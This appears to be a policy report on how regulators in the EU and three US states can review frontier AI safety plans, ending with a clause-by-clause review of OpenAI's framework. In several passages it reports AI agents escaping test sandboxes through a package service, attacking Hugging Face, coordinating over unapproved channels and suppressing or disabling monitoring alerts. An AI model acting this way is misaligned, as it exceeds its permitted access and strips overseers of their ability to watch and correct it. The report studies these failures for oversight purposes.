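| Capability evaluations | Strong | Only for the setting tested | None until someone writes a test | None |

The table excludes safety cases because they are arguments, and each is only as good as its evidence. They still help with settings that the safeguards do not cover, because an author who has to write down exactly where and how people will use the model may notice the gap.

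Capability evaluations come last in this ranking, but developers should keep running them because they are the best evidence that a listed hazard has arrived early, which is one of the most common known failures. If a developer has no other evidence, the reviewer should treat hazards the plan does not describe as unexamined, and ask for limits on the model's access until the developer has tested whether it can isolate, monitor and stop the model in every setting where the model runs.

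## What a regulator can decide and who must prove what

A reviewer can accept a plan, accept it with conditions, demand a revision, or restrict or prohibit the model. An outside evaluator can only recommend one of these decisions. A regulator may be able to enforce it, but the US state laws give regulators far less power over a plan than the EU's AI Act does.

### Which decisions each law allows

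The EU's powers belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

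Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for ignoring a request for information or access, but Article 101 has a single ceiling, and Mondaq applies the 3 percent figure to those failures too.

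| Decision | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The Office checks compliance but issues no approval | No power to approve a plan |
| Accept with conditions | The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding, under Article 93(3) | Only if the developer agrees to conditions to settle a lawsuit |
| Demand revision | Yes, through a request under Article 93(1) | Only if the plan omits something the statute requires |
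| Restrict the model | Yes, under Article 93(1)(c) | No |
| Refuse | No advance permission, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled | No |

Article 93 lets the Commission order developers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but it oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. To order better safeguards, the Commission must therefore first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text allows it to order a model's withdrawal without that finding, if this is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. Developers also have procedural rights, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. They get at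 least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases.

California enforces its law through penalties. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the plan, and section 22757.15 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own plan. No state office can order the developer to lower a threshold or keep a model off the market.

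New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the legislature removed that ban when it rewrote the act to match California's. In Illinois, the Attorney General can sue, and the yearly audits will provide more evidence, but an auditor cannot restrict a model.

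The EU can fine a company with annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A single California penalty could cost it less than pausing training for a day, though a court case would also damage its reputation.

States can try to use their other laws. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards, though some observers doubt the case on free-speech grounds. Such an order would restrict a model far more than any of the three safety-plan laws can.

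### Judging the plan or the developer's conduct

Suppose a plan says that staff will review every serious alert within 48 hours. A reviewer judges *adherence* by checking the records to see whether they did, and *adequacy* by asking whether 48 hours is soon enough when agents could break into another company in one hour.

The three state laws require developers to follow their safety plans but do little to ensure that the plans are adequate. An attorney general can object if a plan leaves out a required topic, or if the developer lies about its risks or breaks its own rules. If the developer honestly publishes a weak rule and follows it, there is no violation. This matters for new capabilities because when a plan fails to cover one, usually no one has broken the plan. OpenAI could have followed its framework fully and still left most of its cyber safeguards off the research model that led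 the attack on Hugging Face.

A law that punishes only broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. If one company commits to pausing within an hour and another to responding "as appropriate", the state can enforce only the first commitment. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" counters this incentive, but a detailed plan can still be weak.

Federal enforcement has a similar limit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, can compare what a company told the public with what it did, but it has no standard for a good safety plan. The FTC is investigating the AI industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each in October, covering incidents, safeguards and marketing,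 and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency had announced no legal action by early November.

The EU can judge both. The duty in Article 55 applies whatever the plan says, so a developer that follows an inadequate plan can still break the law. The Office may find adequacy hard to judge, though. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers have so much discretion over the methods, starting points and formats of their evaluations that the results are difficult to compare. Biological weapons have been on almost every hazard list from the beginning, so evaluations of an ability that appeared last month will be even harder to compare.

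### What the EU has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests by the 26th. More than 30 companies received requests, some about training data and copyright and others about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market.

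OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks. The Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (Diário de Notícias). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

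Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, a regulator that depends on the companies' reports won't learn about events the companies missed.

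As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, a request for measures or a fine. Four months is not long for a new enforcement power, and asking for information first is sensible, but developers release models faster than enforcement is moving. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market, and to verify what developers say about their own models.

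Article 2(8) of the AI Act is also a legal obstacle, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters that this puts the summer's attacks outside the Act, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of that question. The exclusion fits OpenAI's unreleased research model fairly well, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, less well if that model was already on sale. A developer could answer that the test was still research. If that reading prevails, the only one of the four laws that lets a regulator judge adequacy will not apply to the setting where several of the known failures happened.

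### The burden of proof

When a regulator wants to stop a model because of an unprecedented hazard, usually neither it nor the developer can show whether the hazard is real. The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

At present the burden of proof falls mostly on the government. An attorney general has to prove a violation in court. The European Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can order safeguards, and must establish intent or negligence before it can fine anyone. The AI Act puts some of the burden on developers, since those that do not follow the Code of Practice must demonstrate another adequate way to comply. But no developer in the EU or the three states has to prove that a model is safe before using it.

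There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the training records and the staff who noticed the new behaviour, so it can investigate at much lower cost than a regulator. It also earns the profit, while most of the people who could be harmed have no say. And if the regulator has to prove danger, people are least protected from the hazards that nobody can yet test for.

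American chemicals law shows how badly the opposite rule, which makes the regulator prove the risk, can work. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before banning it, and to choose the least burdensome remedy. After a decade of work, the agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency banned no other existing chemical under that provision until Congress changed the law in 2016. The dangers of asbestos were already well known, and a regulator would have far less evidence about a new AI capability.

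The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the regulator is that nobody can prove that an unknown hazard does not exist. If developers had to prove this, the regulator could ask for another test even after a thousand, and an official could refuse any model, for good reasons or bad ones. Smaller companies could not afford the years of testing that large ones could. People would also lose the benefits of harmless models that were refused, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do. These losses are easy to overlook because the people who bear them rarely know it.

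Drug regulation provides some evidence of such losses. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, not only that they are safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more by going without new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

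In an invented example, 100 models have unfamiliar abilities and two of them are dangerous. If developers must prove that their models are safe, regulators stop 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous, they stop 30 percent of the dangerous models and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Moving the burden of proof to developers therefore stops, on average, 1.2 more dangerous models and 8.8 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if letting a dangerous model through does more than about seven times as much harm as stopping a harmless one.

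A ratio of seven is a low threshold for a hazard that could kill thousands of people. But if only one unfamiliar ability in a thousand is dangerous, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 150. Nobody knows the true share, so the burden of proof should depend on how severe and reversible the harm could be, and on whether there is a specific sign of danger. For example, a model that has learned which of its actions people check should require more proof than one that writes unusually good poetry.

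Proving a negative is also less of a problem than it seems, because a developer can show that a hazard is controlled without showing that it is absent. It can test its hazard-independent safeguards and make a safety case for limited use. A fair division of the burden of proof would have the regulator point to a specific observation, such as agents exchanging unauthorised messages, and the developer then show that its safeguards would limit the harm. If the developer can't, the regulator would restrict the model, but it would need more evidence to refuse it outright.

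According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has suggested a simpler rule, that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, though she thought such warnings might be partly marketing. As a legal rule, this would put companies that warn people at a disadvantage to those that keep quiet. The burden of proof should depend on what a model has done, regardless of who reports it.

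### Who decides when the plan says nothing

When a plan does not cover a situation, the developer decides by default. Under the state laws, the developer breaks no rule by continuing. In the EU, the developer still has its duty under Article 55, but the Office can respond only after it finds out.

Within a company, the decision may fall to whoever is working at the time. In June 2026, that was the on-call staff who advised against stopping the ExploitGym run. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a better procedure for the decisions it covers. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. But these people learn of a strange event only if someone recognises that it is theirs to handle.

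The EU Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). In the June case, the executive in charge of the tests would own the risk, a separate risk team would support and monitor that executive, internal or outside auditors would check that the arrangement worked, and the board would oversee all of it. These roles do not settle what happens if the executive wants to continue and the risk team wants to stop, so a plan should say that either can stop the work and that both must agree to restart it.

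Lawmakers could add a rule for potentially severe behaviour that a safety plan does not address. If staff observed such behaviour, the developer would have to notify the regulator within, say, three days and keep the model under restrictions. The regulator would have 30 days to set conditions. If it did nothing, the developer could continue under the same restrictions but not expand the model's use. Developers would therefore not have to wait indefinitely for a decision, and the restrictions would still protect everyone else if the regulator never replied. To avoid too many notices, the rule should cover only signs that people can recognise, such as an agent getting past a security boundary.

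### How aviation writes a standard for something new

Aviation regulators often have to judge a design that their rules did not anticipate. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for an aircraft if it has a "novel or unusual design feature" for which the existing rules are inadequate. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The manufacturer must show that its design meets the special conditions before it can get a certificate.

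Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787, but the existing rules were written for older types, such as nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion batteries store more energy for their weight, but one that overheats can enter thermal runaway, in which heat causes reactions that produce more heat. In 2007 the FAA adopted nine special conditions, one of which required a design that would prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

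So the regulator had identified the right hazard and written a reasonable standard for it. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries had failed by the time the whole fleet had flown roughly 52,000 hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

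At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052,

and the chance of two or more was about 0.0052² / 2, or 1 in 74,000. Bad luck is a very poor explanation. The observed rate was one failure in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction, although two events can give only a rough idea of the true rate.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, concluded in 2014 that a short circuit inside one cell had started a thermal runaway that spread to the others. Boeing had assumed that such a short circuit would make only that cell vent, without a fire, so its design had no requirements for the worst case. The FAA's engineers did not notice the omission. The board had already recommended that the FAA bring in panels of independent experts early when it certifies new technology.

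In this unusual case, the special conditions were adequate on paper, but Boeing and the FAA both accepted weak evidence that the battery adhered to them. An AI regulator could likewise write a good condition requiring that agents be unable to escape a test, then accept a developer's estimate of the escape rate that rests on one mistaken assumption.

The FAA's next step was more encouraging. The agency grounded the aircraft for about three months, until Boeing had added insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the plane. Investigators never established for certain why the cells had failed, but when a cell in another Japan Airlines 787 vented at Tokyo's Narita airport in January 2014, the damage stayed within the battery. Developers hope a hazard-independent safeguard will work as this enclosure did, even when no one knows the cause of the failure.

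A regulator could write similar special conditions for AI. For agents that organise themselves in groups, it might require that agents in separate tests be unable to exchange messages, that an outside team try to defeat this separation, and that the permission end if any agent gets a message through. The regulator could use the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 to help decide when a change is new enough to need such conditions.

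The method depends on the power to withhold permission and on existing rules that set a level of safety, and AI regulators lack both. The FAA can withhold a certificate, so Boeing had to satisfy it before carrying passengers. None of these four laws requires an AI developer to get permission in advance. The closest equivalent is the EU's power to make a developer's commitments binding. The FAA also had decades of ordinary rules to define an "equivalent" level of safety. An AI regulator would have to choose the level itself, and it should say so openly.

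### Who supplies the expertise

A regulator needs people who understand the technology, whether to write special conditions or to judge whether a developer meets them. Before the August deadline, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a study by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

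The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The panel advises on evaluation methods and can send the Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. Article 90 of the AI Act allows such an alert about a model's dangers when the experts suspect a "concrete identifiable risk". This standard is easier to meet for a hazard somebody has already described than for an odd behaviour whose consequences nobody yet understands. The experts also need access to unreleased models to notice such behaviour.

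People who work inside a developer have the best access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and can withhold some information |
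| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The work is useful, and no law required it. Apollo has a team of six for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules improve on the terms METR (2026) disclosed in June, which required OpenAI's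 communications and legal team to approve METR's post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics object that Sam Altman had promised assessors the same kind of access as an employee in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that the company can limit whom the assessors meet and what they see. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also know how the company handled earlier investigations.

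A developer needs some limits on what outside assessors can access, since a leaked security weakness could help an attacker. The problem is that the developer also decides where those limits apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments "protect against blind spots", but they can do so only if assessors may look where the company did not expect them to. A regulator could settle disputes over access, so that a developer could refuse only for a reason the regulator accepted. Hungary has proposed making independent evaluators compulsory in AI laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, though EU ministers who met on 1 December mainly called for more international cooperation.

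thezvi notes a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors may learn a lot about particular models and training runs and still be unable to tell the public whether the company keeps its promises.

How auditors are paid matters as much as what they can access. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. People who audit AI companies will rarely have anything as simple to measure as smoke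 from a chimney, so they will have to rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for bias. States that require audits should consider assigning the auditors.

### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can give an opinion only by comparing the facts with criteria precise enough for two competent people to reach much the same answer, a limit familiar to accountants. For the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, the law provides one set of criteria, the developer's own plan. An auditor can therefore certify that the company ran the tests it promised or reported to its board on time, but only if the plan clearly specifies the tests and deadlines.

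An auditor cannot certify that safeguards are "appropriate" unless somebody has defined that word. One auditor might accept monitoring of 5 percent of an agent's actions, while another might insist on all of them. A developer that pays for its own audit has a reason to hire the first. A new capability may have no criteria at all, and readers could then mistake a clean report for a judgement that the model is safe.

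Accountants have a format for this situation, called agreed-upon procedures. The auditor carries out specified checks and reports the results without an overall opinion. For example, the auditor might report that testers made 40 attempts to get out of a test network, two succeeded, and staff noticed one of them after 50 minutes. Readers can then judge whether that is good enough, which is less convenient than relying on a certificate, but the auditor claims only what they know.

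A shared standard would let auditors reach more conclusions. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These companies have the most experience with frontier models, and common rules would make their plans easier to compare. But they would also be writing the rules they are judged by, so they may require only what they all already do.

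Its standards could gain legal weight without a new law, because California requires developers to describe in their plans how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. A developer that wrote such a standard into its plan would have to follow it, and the Attorney General could sue if it did not. Regulators should therefore check who votes on the standards, whether outside experts can publish objections, and whether each standard includes duties for behaviour it does not name.

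## One published plan reviewed step by step

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a convenient plan for trying out the five questions because it is short, public and legally binding in California, where it is the company's whole safety plan under SB 53. In the EU, it is only the public summary of a fuller document that the AI Office receives in confidence. If the framework omits a procedure, the California plan lacks it, but the fuller EU document may still include it.

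OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, and that version still seems to be current in early December. *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports an update on 10 September that changed only the formatting. The service monitors the web page that introduces the framework, so it could miss a new version of the document itself. But OpenAI promises to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and it does not appear to have published one.

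The verdicts below judge what OpenAI promises in this text. Its practice may be better or worse.

### The hazard list: partly met

OpenAI's definition of the risks it must manage includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models. This definition is broader than the California one it draws on. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as only one example of severe harm, and the harm need not come from one of the statute's three kinds of conduct. A model that gave forty hospitals bad advice about drug doses could fall under OpenAI's definition but not the state's.

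The list is narrower than the definition. OpenAI writes that the definition "currently addresses" cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which leaves out bad medical advice. The word "currently" leaves room for a fifth category, but OpenAI gives no rule for adding one. It refers only to a "holistic risk assessment process", although its older Preparedness Framework has five published criteria.

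Some entries also lack detail. Nuclear and radiological weapons share a heading with biological and chemical ones, but none of the tiers describes a nuclear ability. Manipulation has no tiers. Loss of control has three, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement. Yet the table of tiers omits self-improvement, the one part that OpenAI treats as settled.

The loss-of-control tiers would be hard to apply. One sign of tier 3 is that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", so evaluators would have to recognise that a model had become good at evading their monitoring. Testing the monitoring with planted misbehaviour could help them measure this, but OpenAI does not describe a method. Tier 2 lists expert-level work and the ability to evade detection, and OpenAI does not make clear whether a model needs both. The top cyber tier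 is clearer because it joins its two conditions with a capitalised "OR".

OpenAI would probably reply that its four categories are the ones the EU Code specifies, and that calling a tier exploratory is more honest than inventing a precise one. Both points are fair, and the list alone would earn a "met", but the rule for extending it would not.

### The search for other hazards: cannot be judged

OpenAI reports having "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but does not name them. It lists the information it uses, including its own research, literature reviews, market analyses, advice from governments and outside experts, monitoring after release, and investigations of incidents. These are sensible sources, but the public text does not cover who searches for risks, how often, in which settings, or what happens to the hazards OpenAI considers and rejects.

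The verbs are also weak. Risk assessment "may take place" during development. All three sentences in the section on outside experts use "may" with the main verb. Under the EU Code, a developer generally needs outside evaluators unless it can show that a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, so this wording is weaker than OpenAI's European commitments.

The verdict is "cannot be judged" because the company's report to the AI Office has to describe the search. A reviewer in California, however, has no fuller plan to consult and could reasonably conclude that this question is not met. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed safety plans must be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

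OpenAI's framework says it "may" use outside assessors, and it now has four. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, which is a real improvement. But the pilot is separate from the framework, so OpenAI could let it lapse without changing the framework.

### The response to something new: not met

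The public text does not set out safeguards for any tier, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes each tier as carrying its own. OpenAI writes only that it tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment, "as appropriate". A model can therefore move from tier 1 to tier 2 without triggering any safeguard named in the plan.

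OpenAI's one firm promise is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. For earlier stages, OpenAI writes that a model within those levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that OpenAI would not approve a model above those levels, but it never says so or specifies who would stop the work.

After release, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. Any one of three conditions excuses it from an update:

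- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

The first exception is less serious than it looks, because OpenAI separately treats riskier uses of an unchanged model as a possible reason to update. The second makes sense if the new model arrives on time with its own report, but it might not. Suppose OpenAI had skipped an update in September because it expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra within a month. When it shelved that model, the reason for skipping the update would have disappeared, but the text would not have required OpenAI to go back and do it. The third exception relies on OpenAI's own comparison, which is least reliable when its tests have missed a new ability.

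OpenAI also mentions lighter evaluations between full assessments, which it "may from time to time" conduct at "appropriate trigger points". The EU Code requires signatories to choose these points and justify them in the plan, but the public text gives only two examples. OpenAI assesses the framework itself at least once a year, counting from when California's SB 53 and the EU Code took effect. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, so by that count the first assessment is due around the start of 2027. The company's legal staff can take new capabilities and other companies' incidents into account, but no specific event requires them to start an assessment early.

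Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's likely reply that an internal incident response plan contains the missing procedures, and in the public description OpenAI promises action only "if necessary". OpenAI could also cite the rules it adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, such as the 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts. Those rules are not in the plan, but adding them would change this verdict.

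In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A good reason to want a statute is that it would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI could have added the same requirement to its own framework that month, and SB 53 would have made it enforceable against the company.

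### Evidence when there is no test: partly met

In the plan's best clause for new capabilities, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. OpenAI also records conditions when it accepts a model's risks, and a reviewer could treat these as the defeaters of a safety case.

The lower-bound clause is in tension with OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the plan that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If a score shows only the least that a model can do, a low score cannot rule this out unless OpenAI also knows how much higher the true ability might be. The size of the safety margin is therefore very important.

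Suppose a score of 50 percent on a set of hacking tasks would indicate tier 2, and a new model scores 42 percent. If better tools added 5 points to the previous model's score in the months after its release, the new model will probably stay below the threshold. If they added 15 points, OpenAI should already treat the new model as tier 2. The company promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't publish their size or a method for choosing it.

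For an ability with no test, OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets staff consider odd behaviour that no evaluation measures, but also decide afterwards which evidence counts. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation. It does not publish these estimates, so a reviewer could ask for the loss-of-control estimate and check whether it covers groups of agents.

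OpenAI also writes that it "treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when it could not rule that out. That was good practice, but the sentence does not commit the company to doing so again.

OpenAI would probably object that a fixed margin gives false precision and goes out of date whenever tools improve. It could still publish its method for setting each margin, such as using the largest gain that new tools have produced on any earlier model.

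### Who decides: partly met

OpenAI specifies who can propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, and puts its legal department in charge of the process. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the directors of OpenAI's Irish company see material changes "for oversight". The text does not make clear whether either group can reject a change.

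For decisions about models, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework. Under that plan, the chief executive or a delegate decides on the advice of a safety group. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI could therefore relax its own rules because a competitor was careless, and it would judge for itself whether the condition was met.

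The plan rightly puts the burden of proof on staff at release, because they have to document why the remaining risk is acceptable. But no outsider has to accept their reasons, and the public text names nobody who can stop a test or a training run. The company's account of its practice in November is better, since a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. But OpenAI still writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the safety group, so a reviewer should ask which decisions the group does not see.

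OpenAI could answer that its chief executive is accountable to a board, as in any company, and that a small advisory group cannot examine every experiment. That is reasonable for routine work, but an engineer would not know from that answer whom to call when an agent does something nobody has seen before.

### Whether OpenAI has followed the text

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. Forlini reports that the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

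The text partly supports each side. OpenAI promises to document the results of its assessments and to "publish details of these assessments" when a model launches, which favours the Midas Project. But it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never expressly promises to publish the tiers.

The omission matters little for cyber offence, because the wording of the tiers closely follows the levels in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone can infer that Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, belongs in tier 3. No similar inference is possible for loss of control. The closest rating in the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is that none of the three models reached High for AI self-improvement, which does not show how well the models can evade monitoring.

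According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. One of the framework's examples of tier 2 is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring. The case also seems to fit the framework's narrow part on internal use, which concerns models getting around oversight. If OpenAI had published a tier, outsiders would have known how serious it considered this.

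The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims more broadly that companies seem to drop their commitments whenever these conflict with releasing a model. The missing tiers fit that pattern but do not prove it, since OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them.

### What the clauses required before July

The framework had been in place for about six weeks when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The table lists what each clause required of OpenAI in that time and what someone reading it in June could have noticed.

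| Clause | What it required before the attack | What a reader could see in June |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material" risks | Attention to harm of a kind OpenAI could foresee | No duty to plan for unforeseeable harm |
| Four categories | Assessment of cyber offence and loss of control | Both relevant hazards were listed |
| Exploratory tiers | A rough rating before release | No tier described agents acting as a group |
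| Internal use covered "in some cases" | Apparently nothing for a research model under test | The gap itself |
| Test results as a lower bound | Caution when deciding on a release | No similar rule for setting up a dangerous test |
| Six-monthly report checks | Probably nothing yet | Three broad exceptions |
| Yearly assessment | Probably nothing yet | A long interval |
| Outside experts "may" advise | Nothing | No duty to consult anyone |
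| Sandboxes with "restricted egress by default" | Limits on outgoing connections | No list of exceptions |

The internal-use clause mattered most. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has "deployed externally", and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because OpenAI released it on 9 July, days before the attack. The clause refers to released models regardless of how they are being used, so on a literal reading the framework covered Sol even while it was running in a test. OpenAI could answer that the assessment of a released model concerns what its users can do with it.

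The sandbox clause did apply to research. It appears in a table of security measures, in a row about threats from employees. "Egress" means outgoing network traffic, so OpenAI may have literally kept this promise, since the agents got out through the package service rather than a direct connection. Some had already done so at least two days before the framework came out, but there is no evidence that its writers knew this.

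According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls, "collaborate through unapproved channels" and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The framework's section on loss of control anticipates the first and third but does not mention agents collaborating.

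### What a reviewer could have known in June

A careful reader in June could have seen that the framework left most research outside its risk process. The Preparedness Framework did not fill the gap, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model only before deployment. Critics had also questioned the safeguards for internal use well before the attack, most recently in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded at the time that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), but the framework it published three months later did not clarify it.

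However, these critics were concerned with internal deployment and do not seem to have singled out evaluations. A reader also could not have known about the package service, the agents' message board or the decision to leave the monitors off. To find those, a reader would have had to follow up by asking which settings the monitors covered, and outsiders had little power to insist on an answer. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena only in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

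The state takes a stronger view of what OpenAI itself could have known. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on this. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good argument that the lawsuit is unfair, but the plan covers foreseeable risks, and a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The labs may, however, have recognised its seriousness only after July.

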